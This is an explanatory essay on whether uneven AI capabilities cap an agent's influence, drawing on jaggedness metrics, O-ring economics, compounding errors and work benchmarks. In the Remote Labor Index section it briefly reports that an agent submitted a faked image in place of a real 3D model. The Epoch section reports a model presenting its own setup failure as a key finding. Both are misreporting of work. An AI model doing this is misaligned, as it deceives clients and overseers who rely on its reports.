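# Does a jagged capability profile cap an AI agent's real-world influence?

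## The question, and how uneven ability is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code environment, email or a bank account. Current agents do some expert work well but fail at other things that most people find easy, and researchers disagree about how far this unevenness limits what an agent can achieve in the world. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a San Francisco shop, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By September 2026 the shop had made no profit, and its starting $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

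One unprofitable shop is weak evidence, since human shopkeepers often lose money in their first months too. But it raises the general question of whether an agent that is strong at most parts of a job and weak at one or two will have its overall results determined by the weak parts.

### Terms

An agent's influence is the money, computing power, access, customers and sway over people's decisions that it gains or directs. The definition includes what an agent directs because it may own nothing and still decide what a company card buys.

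A jagged profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the usual human pattern. People are uneven too, but their skills tend to come in familiar combinations. It is usually safe to assume that a person who can negotiate a lease will remember signing it, but it is not safe to assume the same of an AI model.

Two possible weaknesses, poor calibration and poor long-horizon judgement, matter especially for influence. Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent is 80% confident in each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them are true. A badly calibrated agent's confidence is a poor guide to when it should check its work or ask for help. Long-horizon judgement is the ability to choose and revise goals, priorities and risks well over days or months. An agent can carry out each step correctly and still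 lack this judgement, for example by placing every candle order without error but filling a shop with far too many candles. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes roughly this scene at Luna's shop.

### What "cap" could mean

In the strict sense, a cap is a limit on influence that remains however much the agent's strong skills improve, as long as its weak skill stays the same. Under such a cap, an agent that cannot keep track of its own commitments would, past some point, gain no more influence from better copywriting or faster coding.

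A milder claim is that a weakness reduces what an agent gains from each of its strong skills. An agent that botches one order in five still earns more when it gets better at the other four, though less than it would if it botched none. In this case, the weakness doesn't set a ceiling, and a strong enough skill can make up for it.

Alternatively, the weakness may only delay the agent's influence, which stays low until someone repairs the weak skill or works around it with a better model, a human employee, or a scaffold (software around a model that gives it memory, tools, checks or helper agents). The same agent can face both a ceiling and a delay, because the ceiling lasts as long as the weakness does, which may be six months or ten years.

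These claims call for different evidence. To tell a hard ceiling from a lower return, one has to improve a strong skill while leaving the weak one alone, and see whether the results flatten or keep rising. Testing whether the limit is temporary requires supplying the missing skill or waiting for the next few models.

An agent can stay poor for reasons other than lack of skill. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the lab's business-running agents struggled with long-term planning and general judgement, which are matters of ability. It also found that they regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. That looks more like a matter of disposition, meaning what an agent tends to do or refuse rather than what it is able to do. An agent can also be limited by what it is permitted to do. Stan reported that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee, people at the lab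 reviewed the recommendation and carried it out themselves.

The categories are sometimes hard to tell apart. *On Running a Real Business*, a text in Luna's own voice, lists a body and a way to create accounts on some communication sites "even with permission" among the things Luna lacks. The missing body is an inability, but the missing accounts could come from the sites' rules, the agent's tools, or both. All of these limits look the same on a balance sheet, but some last longer than others. An owner can lift a restriction in an afternoon, a developer can often change a disposition with further training, and a missing ability may take years of research to develop.

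### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The observation that machines struggle with what people find easy is much older than language models. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation and low-level perception took a great deal, so a machine could beat people at reasoning and fail at perception. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

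Language models were also uneven at text tasks. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied knowledge workers who used AI and introduced the term still used for this unevenness, a "jagged frontier" between the tasks AI could do and the tasks it could not. Two tasks that seemed equally hard to people could fall on opposite sides of this frontier.

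The models in that study are long out of date, and the 2023 frontier is almost no guide to where the frontier is now. The finding about appearances is still more relevant. As Morris and colleagues point out, users who see a high peak may overestimate the rest of the profile and trust the system too much. This misplaced trust can both help and hurt an agent's influence. It ends in losses, but until then the agent may get access and money that its weaker skills would not have earned.

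Later work has tried to measure the whole profile. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) took ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human cognitive abilities, and adapted psychologists' tests to AI systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as broadly capable as a person.) The models did well in domains that rely on knowledge but had a critical deficit in storing long-term memories. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight clusters of ability for several systems. Language, social cognition, and knowledge of facts and meanings were among the strongest, while planning actions, instrumental reasoning, and keeping track of unseen objects were among the weakest.

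These weaknesses are a problem for an agent running a business, since long-horizon judgement depends heavily on memory and planning. The systems also had much the same order of strengths and weaknesses, even where their overall levels differed. This is weak evidence that an owner couldn't avoid the weaknesses by switching models, but it doesn't settle whether a scaffold could make up for them.

### The jaggedness index

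Morris and colleagues propose a way to quantify how uneven an AI's abilities are. The first step is to choose a list of things to compare, which can be cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the tasks that people actually use AI for. Cognitive lists are short and principled, but Morris and colleagues concede that without further research it may be hard to tell whether a peak or valley on such a list carries over to real-world impact.

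The next step is to choose a human baseline, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. The baseline is a group because any single person's abilities are uneven. The model's z-score on each task $i$ is its score $x_i$ minus the human average $\mu_i$, divided by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The z-score is thus the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people in general therefore counts as smooth.

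Some z-scores would be enormous, because software can outdo people by absurd margins. So the authors clip them at a limit $C$, for which they suggest 3:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all $N$ tasks, where $\bar z'$ is their mean:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

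It runs from 0, when the model is equally far above or below people at everything, up to $C$.

The paper applies the method to two tasks and two models, which newer models have since overtaken. The mathematics problems come from AIME 2025, a 15-question contest for strong American school students. The visual reasoning puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, where the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

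| Model | Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | -1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores average 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so its index is 1.50. With only two tasks, the index is always half the gap between the scores. Gemini 3 Pro's scores average 1.38 and its index is 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks and also more even, because it gained more in visual reasoning than in mathematics. In one generation, visual reasoning, the weaker skill, rose from about the bottom sixth of people to above the human average, as the delay reading would predict. But two tasks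 are far too few to support that conclusion, and the paper gives the numbers only to illustrate the method.

The index in this example depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The paper treats the contest entrants as experts, but the comparison group for the visual puzzles is not expert. Measured against adults in general, the mathematics scores would presumably reach the limit of 3. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, which changes the levels but preserves the trend.

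A bigger problem for predicting influence is that the index does not identify the weak skill. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores were swapped, so that it was poor at mathematics and excellent at visual puzzles, its index would still be 1.50. The index also doesn't show how many skills are weak. A system that scored 2 on nine skills and -1 on a tenth would have an index of 0.9. So would a system that scored 2 on five skills and 0.2 on the other five, although it would be above the human average at all ten. If the first system's weak skill were keeping track of money, the two would perform very differently at running a shop.

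Other measures of spread would distinguish the two imaginary systems. *ReLE* (2026), a test system for Chinese language models, scores unevenness across 22 dimensions, adjusting each for how hard leading models find it. *ReLE* also notes that the gap between the best and worst skill would work as a measure. That gap is 3 for the first imaginary system and 1.8 for the second, but it still does not show whether the goal requires the worst skill.

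Whether a jagged capability profile caps an agent's influence depends on what the agent has to do and how often. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a related point about reliability. A benchmark usually counts each region of the task space once, while users encounter each region in proportion to its size. Suppose the space is ten units long and splits into regions of nine units and one unit, and that the average error in a region is a sixth of its length, as in that model. A benchmark that counts both regions equally gives an average error of 0.83, but a user whose tasks fall evenly across the space encounters an average error of 1.37.

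An agent's tasks also draw on some skills more than others, depending on its goal. An agent running a shop needs to keep accounts every week but may never need to solve a grid puzzle. So an agent's weakest link, the skill whose improvement would most raise the overall result, may not be its lowest-scoring skill. Finding it requires both the full capability profile and a description of the job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, at least preserves the profile by comparing a system with a human sample on ten separate faculties.

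### Two opposed hypotheses

Morris and colleagues then ask what effects jaggedness would have in the world and propose two opposing hypotheses.

A highly jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complex plan across several domains on its own. It would still depend on people to fill its gaps, and they would probably watch it more closely. Compared with a system with more even abilities, it would arguably pose less risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI.

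The other possibility is that AI systems with modest general ability but very strong skills in some areas could transform society long before they reach general competence. Someone waiting for general competence would miss the change. One suggested example is AI research, where engineering work is often the bottleneck, so a system that is very strong at coding might speed up the research even if its own research ideas stayed mediocre.

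The reassuring and alarming hypotheses could both be true, because the first is about what a system can do alone and the second allows for people to supply what it lacks. Much then depends on whether the people who fill an agent's gaps also oversee it, and they may not. For example, a clerk who stocks the shelves because the agent has no body makes up for a weakness without supervising the agent.

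The paper also takes a position between the two. It considers systems whose floor stays at "Emerging", the lowest level of general ability on the scale it uses, less likely to have large effects on society, whatever their peaks. Even a system that reasons very well in mathematics, it argues, probably needs some minimum of memory or planning. This is close to a claim of a hard ceiling, but it applies only below a threshold. The paper does not say where the threshold lies, and it leaves open what strong peaks could do above a higher floor.

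They expect jaggedness to last, but grant that it may be a passing stage on the way to more general systems. They call for empirical research on how jaggedness relates to real-world risk but offer none of their own. The paper's only measurements are the scores from the two tests, neither of which involves earning money, gaining access or persuading anyone.

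## How far one weak skill can hold back the whole

Suppose an agent tries to earn money from a small software product. It has to find out what customers want (which it does successfully with probability 0.95), build the product (0.99), sell it (0.20), keep the accounts (0.90) and deal with complaints (0.90). The average is 0.79, but how well the business does depends on how the five skills combine.

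### Ways of combining skills

One formula covers most of the possibilities. Let $s_i$ be the agent's level at each of $n$ skills, and let $p$ be a number that sets how far strength at one skill makes up for weakness at another. The overall result is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Mathematicians call this the generalised mean. For values of $p$ up to 1, economists know it as the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. They describe it by the elasticity $\sigma = 1/(1-p)$, which is high when one input can easily replace another. With equal weights on all five skills, the example agent gets these results:

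| $p$ | Elasticity $\sigma$ | Special case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | Average | 0.79 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | Geometric mean | 0.69 |
| -1 | 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 0.54 |
| approaching $-\infty$ | 0 | Minimum | 0.20 |
| approaching $+\infty$ | outside the CES range | Maximum | 0.99 |

The formula also gives the exact condition for a strict cap. If the four strong skills could improve forever, the result would level off whenever $p$ is below 0, which means an elasticity below 1. At $p=-1$ it could never exceed five times the level of the weak skill, and under the minimum it could never exceed the weak skill itself. If $p$ is 0 or more, the result would keep growing, and the weak skill would only lower the return on the strong skills. At $p=0$, for example, one strong skill would have to improve 32-fold to double the result.

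Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the formula to the ten ability scores in *A Definition of AGI*. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 58% under the average, but 16% under the geometric mean and 0% under the harmonic mean, because it had scored zero at storing long-term memories. The geometric mean would also be 0% if Fourati hadn't replaced that zero with a tiny positive number. The overall score depends heavily on $p$, but the value of $p$ is an assumption.

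Different rules can also apply at different levels of the same job. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), a study of which occupations AI could take over, uses the minimum within a task and a weighted average across tasks. If AI can do four of a task's five activities perfectly and the fifth not at all, the task scores 0 rather than 0.8, but the occupation's score loses only that task's share. Similarly, a botched delivery at a shop ruins one order but not the others. Edward Lazear's model of entrepreneurs, by contrast, applies the minimum across all of a person's skills.

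### The O-ring model

Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is the classic account of work in which one failure spoils everything. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low temperature. Kremer also points out that companies with superb design, manufacturing and accounting can fail because of bad marketing.

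In the model, production takes $n$ tasks. A worker's skill $q_i$ is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A skill of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or work that always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i\right)nB$$

where $k$ is capital, $\alpha$ sets how much capital adds, and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. The important part is the product of the skills. For the example agent it is 0.15, far below the average of 0.79.

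Raising the agent's building skill from 0.99 to 1 increases the product of the probabilities only from 0.152 to 0.154. Doubling its selling skill from 0.20 to 0.40 doubles the product to 0.30. Even if the agent were perfect at everything except selling, it would succeed only 20% of the time. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so their product cannot exceed the smallest of them.

That ceiling applies to the chance of success, but not necessarily to income. An agent that is better at building might make a product that sells for ten times as much. This would raise $B$ tenfold, and expected income with it, even if the agent still made a sale only one time in five. In the O-ring model, a weak skill therefore caps an agent's income only if the agent's strong skills can no longer make each success more valuable.

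Weak skills also reduce the benefit of improving strong ones. Kremer calculates that halving everyone's skill at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts both output and the value of improving any other skill by 75%. For the example agent, a given improvement in building is worth a quarter as much as it would be if selling were 0.80.

Kremer supports the model with broad economic patterns, such as secretaries earning more at major law firms than at local ones, and rich countries specialising in complicated products. None of these patterns involves AI, and Kremer grants that each could have other causes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, is more relevant. It reports that agents that get most individual tool calls right, or meet most of the constraints on a plan, still frequently fail the whole task. This would happen if skill levels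 multiply together, but also if the weakest skill alone sets the result.

### Errors over many steps

Long tasks are also hard for an agent with no obvious weak skill, because the success probabilities of the steps multiply. If each of $N$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all of them succeed with probability $p^N$. At 99% per step, all 100 steps of a task succeed 37% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the chance drops below half at 69 steps.

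*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looks at the same arithmetic from the other side. The longest task an agent can complete with success rate $s$ has

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50% success rate, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a short test, makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

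A task's length can also turn an agent's highest-scoring skill into its weakest link. Suppose the agent's 0.99 for building is its accuracy on one coding step, and the product takes 200 of them. The agent would then build the whole product correctly 13% of the time, and the business as a whole would succeed about 2% of the time. Perfecting the coding step would multiply the business's chance of success by about 7.5, compared with 5 for perfecting selling.

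An agent can get most of that gain without making fewer mistakes. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten before they do harm, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. A 100-step task then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%, and a 200-step task 82% instead of 13%. If an agent is already good at each step, noticing mistakes can be its weakest skill. Kremer describes how Rembrandt used a version of this safeguard. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable.

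These calculations assume that every step is equally risky and that errors are independent, but neither assumption is safe. An agent with 99% accuracy could make exactly one error in every run of 100 steps and never complete a run without errors. Or it could get every step wrong in one run out of 100 and make no errors in the others, so 99% of its runs would be error-free.

Errors seem to lead to further errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for an older model, GPT-4, in a coding scaffold, where 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Difficult files may explain part of the gap, since they would cause both the first failure and the later ones. Better evidence comes from experiments that planted wrong answers in a model's earlier output and found lower accuracy afterwards. In the paper's mathematical model, success over long runs depends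 mainly on how readily the agent detects and recovers from errors.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents' lower success on longer tasks could be explained by a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* suggests the opposite, that long runs fail more often than they would at a constant risk, because agents rarely undo early errors.

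According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), comparing success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure per step changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 1% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average risk is only 2.2%, even though the risk never changed within any task. Forecasts for tasks much longer than those already tested therefore rest partly on a guess about how risk changes within a task.

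### Four ways around a weak skill

An agent that sells badly can choose work that needs no selling. Its other four skills multiply to 0.76, five times the result with selling included, so such work is better if success pays more than a fifth as much. This helps only if suitable work exists and the agent or its owner recognises the weakness before committing money, since an agent that overrates its own selling will not look for other work.

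The agent can also buy the skill from a person or another system. A salesperson with a success rate of 0.80 would raise the example agent's result from 0.15 to 0.61, so the agent would gain by hiring them for anything less than 46% of the product's full value. But it needs access to such people, permission to hire them and enough judgement to tell good ones from bad. Kremer points out that bottlenecks do the most damage where trade cannot get around them. McDonald's in Russia could not buy good enough beef locally or import it, so it had to organise its own production.

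The price of the missing skill may rise as the agent improves at everything else. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When machines take over some tasks, the worker spends more time on the rest, which become more valuable because they now multiply better work, so the worker's income can rise. If the example agent became perfect at everything but selling, the same salesperson would add 60% of full value instead of 46%, and could ask for more. Buying the skill would remove the limit on output, but the agent might not keep most of the gain.

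Handing work between AI and people also takes effort. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps that must all succeed. AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain, with a person checking only the final output. If AI suits five steps out of ten, the work needs only one check when those steps are side by side, but five when they alternate with human steps. To avoid breaking the chain, a firm may even give AI a step that people do better.

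Demirer and colleagues compared the model with data on business processes and on which tasks people already give to AI. The steps that AI performs did tend to be adjacent, and AI performed a smaller share of the steps suited to it when those steps were more scattered. The data are observational, but they suggest that where a weak skill is needed in the process matters as well as how weak it is. An agent that needs help once, at the end, is much easier to support than one that needs help after every second step. The model also implies that better AI may change little until longer chains become worthwhile, and then change a great deal at once. So if an agent's results stay flat while its strong skills improve, it could still be below that threshold rather than at a permanent cap.

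An agent can also use a strong skill in place of the weak one. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and gives two examples. Models that cannot store long-term memories work with very large amounts of text at once, such as a whole codebase. Models that recall facts unreliably look them up with a search tool. The substitute has to do the same job at the scale the goal requires, and the paper argues that these two often don't. Holding all the text in view takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. A search tool finds facts but does not give the agent a growing memory of its own experience.

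Finally, the agent can try many times. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success ($1-0.98^{100}$). Retrying moves the rule from multiplication towards the maximum, because only the best attempt counts. Kremer mentions a small human example, a backup pilot who takes over if the first one fails. An owner can run a hundred copies of an AI agent far more easily than hire a hundred pilots.

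The difficulty is that copies of one model share its weaknesses. If the 2% means that the agent can always solve two problems in a hundred and never the other 98, then a hundred attempts at one problem succeed 2% of the time, just as one attempt does. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent votes $N$ attempts are worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

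$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

If errors have a correlation of 0.3 across attempts, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. The formula applies to majority votes, not to the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, but shared errors make extra attempts less useful in both cases.

Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made rough estimates of quantities, the errors in two answers correlated at about 0.91 if they came from the same model and at 0.59 if they came from different models. Mixing models therefore helps, but much of the error is still shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer,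 so errors may become more correlated as models improve.

Making many attempts also helps only if someone can tell which one worked. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, though some of these were presumably lucky guesses. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. Success is easy to recognise when a computer can check a proof and harder when the output is a business plan. To be worthwhile at a 2% success rate, each attempt must also cost less than a fiftieth of what a success pays, counting any damage to the agent's reputation as part of the cost.

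### Does the weakest component limit a mind?

*A Definition of AGI* compares an artificial mind to an engine and holds that its weakest components ultimately constrain it. If this means that a system is only as capable as the lowest of its scores on the paper's ten abilities, the paper's own results are evidence against it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on memory storage, so they would rate as equally capable, yet GPT-5 scored higher on seven of the other nine abilities. The paper also describes "capability contortions", in which strengths partly cover for a weakness, and this implies an elasticity of substitution above zero. The paper's overall score is a plain average. The authors warn that this can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

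Fourati offers some evidence for a stricter rule. GPT-5's score, averaged over values of $p$ from -1 to 1, is 24%. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 24% is closer to that range than 58% is. But the two scales are unrelated, so the percentages could be close by chance, and ARC-AGI-2 tests neither a whole mind nor a whole business.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a missing ability limits an agent on tasks that need it and for which the agent has no good substitute. Even this claim is about cognition, not influence. *A Definition of AGI* does not try to predict economic effects, and it notes that the iPhone generated billions without being generally intelligent. It also describes an AI that could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself, and says such a system might arrive before AGI.

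Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowering Real-World*, a survey of agents in industry, that the weakest-link rule holds for open, changing and long tasks but not for simple, tightly constrained ones. They call the rule the "wooden barrel theory", after a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest plank. A question-answering bot hardly needs long-term memory or complex planning, so being weak at them doesn't hold it back. A software engineering agent has to write code, track how files depend on each other, plan the work and fix its own errors, and the project can fail if it lacks any one of these skills.

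This argument rests on examples, but the reasoning above supports it. Small error rates compound over long tasks. Open tasks make it harder for the agent to avoid its weak skills, because it cannot know in advance which skills it will need. Workarounds can stop working when conditions change. However, there may be no single weakest skill to fix. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, concludes that planning, memory, execution and training all affect whether long tasks succeed, and that no single component decides it.

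Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, argues that people will reorganise work around what AI does well. In Coey's simple model, skills multiply as in the O-ring model, but a good scaffold sends each task to whichever of the human and the AI is better at it:

$$Y = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\max\{q_i^{H},\ q_i^{AI}\}$$

Suppose a person has a skill of 0.80 at all five parts of the software business. Alone, the person scores 0.33 and the agent 0.15. Together they score 0.61 if the person does the one part the agent is weak at and the agent does the rest. On this view, uneven AI becomes economically valuable well before it matches people at everything.

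The result depends on being able to divide the work, and Coey acknowledges that some jobs are too messy to divide. If customers want one contact, the same party has to handle both sales and complaints, so the agent's 0.90 for complaints can't be used without its 0.20 for sales. The person should then take both, and the result drops to 0.54. Coey replies that today's jobs took shape before AI, so firms will have an incentive to make them easier to split. Someone must also know which tasks to hand over, and an agent that could judge this itself would be especially valuable.

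Coey agrees with the weakest-link view that an agent working alone through a fixed sequence of tasks will do poorly if it is bad at any one of them. But Coey doesn't expect the sequence to stay fixed, and thinks people will build new sequences made up entirely of tasks that AI does better than humans. That would raise the output of businesses that use AI, but it would raise an agent's own influence only if the agent decides how to arrange the work or controls the proceeds.

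### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same mathematics to economic growth. They treat the economy's output as a CES combination of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Even if machines produced an infinite amount at every task but one, total output could not exceed the output of the remaining task. They calculate that 87% of productivity growth in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks rather than from improving machines at the same ones.

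They then simulate the future. If AI follows historical patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when automation removes the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary. Automation speeds up growth in both cases, and in the faster one, weak links delay the explosion by decades but don't prevent it.

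In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, when in practice high rewards would draw inventors to the bottlenecks. Coey adds that a fast-growing supply of digital workers could directly relieve the shortage of human labour, the main limit on growth in the model. These objections are reasonable, but Coey has not modelled them and concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to model.

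Results for a whole economy do not transfer directly to a single agent, because an economy has to get all its essential tasks done, while an agent can do a few and leave the rest to others. In an earlier model by Jones, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, inputs that depend on each other create weak links in production, but the most productive suppliers count disproportionately because consumers can easily switch between finished goods. An agent that makes one part of a product extremely well may gain from this disproportionate weight if other firms take care of the weak links.

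Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. For example, someone could do great damage by using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system, even if the same AI would be very bad at running a bank.

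## Benchmarks of single skills and of whole jobs

If one weak skill can spoil a product, an agent could do very well on tests of single skills and still fail at most whole jobs. Some recent scores are consistent with this. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of whole freelance projects.

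A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that many freelance projects need 3D modelling or video editing, which neither of the other tests covers. So it matters how the projects fail as well as how often.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most for clients on freelance platforms. The projects span 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and audio production. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

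The agent gets the client's brief and the files needed for the job, and returns the finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which a majority accepts the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported automation rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

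The agents of 2025 often failed in ways that a glance at the work would have revealed. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the outputs, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and some outputs had more than one of these problems. Some videos, for example, lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. Checking would then be the skill that most limited the agents in those projects, since better code adds little if the agent can't see that the game looks wrong.

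The July results are consistent with that diagnosis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article about the results, describes a new scaffold in which a second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, credited this loop with turning extra spending into better work. But the models were also newer, and Fable 5 could spend $150 on each project while the others were limited to $50, so it is unclear from the scores how much the checking contributed.

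Checking was still a weak skill, even with that help. The AI graders that the Center tried in place of people overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the model.

The 41.3% rate compares Fable 5.2's work on each project with that of a professional who specialises in that kind of work, so it does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 41.3% as capable as a freelancer. An architect would presumably fail most of the audio projects. An agent that fails more than half the index may therefore still cover a wider range of work than any of the people it is compared with. To earn money, it needs only one kind of well-paid project that it can do reliably.

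### A research group's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller test in which it knew exactly what good work looked like. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from the group's own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and study design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

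In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria. Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that met 100%, and every piece of work at the 65% level would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. That error would have made the conclusion wrong even if the rest of the experiment had been flawless.

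*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Epoch removes tasks that models can already do, so the claim that no model passed any task is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced acceptable charts in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The test also has few tasks, so a handful could account for much of the 17-point gap.

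When an agent meets 82% of the criteria but passes no tasks, how much this limits it depends on who receives the work. An editor can fix the remaining 18% and may save a lot of time. An agent working alone would deliver the flawed version to a client.

### Time horizons

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, runs an agent on each task six times, and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not the agent's running time, which is usually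 several times shorter than the person's.

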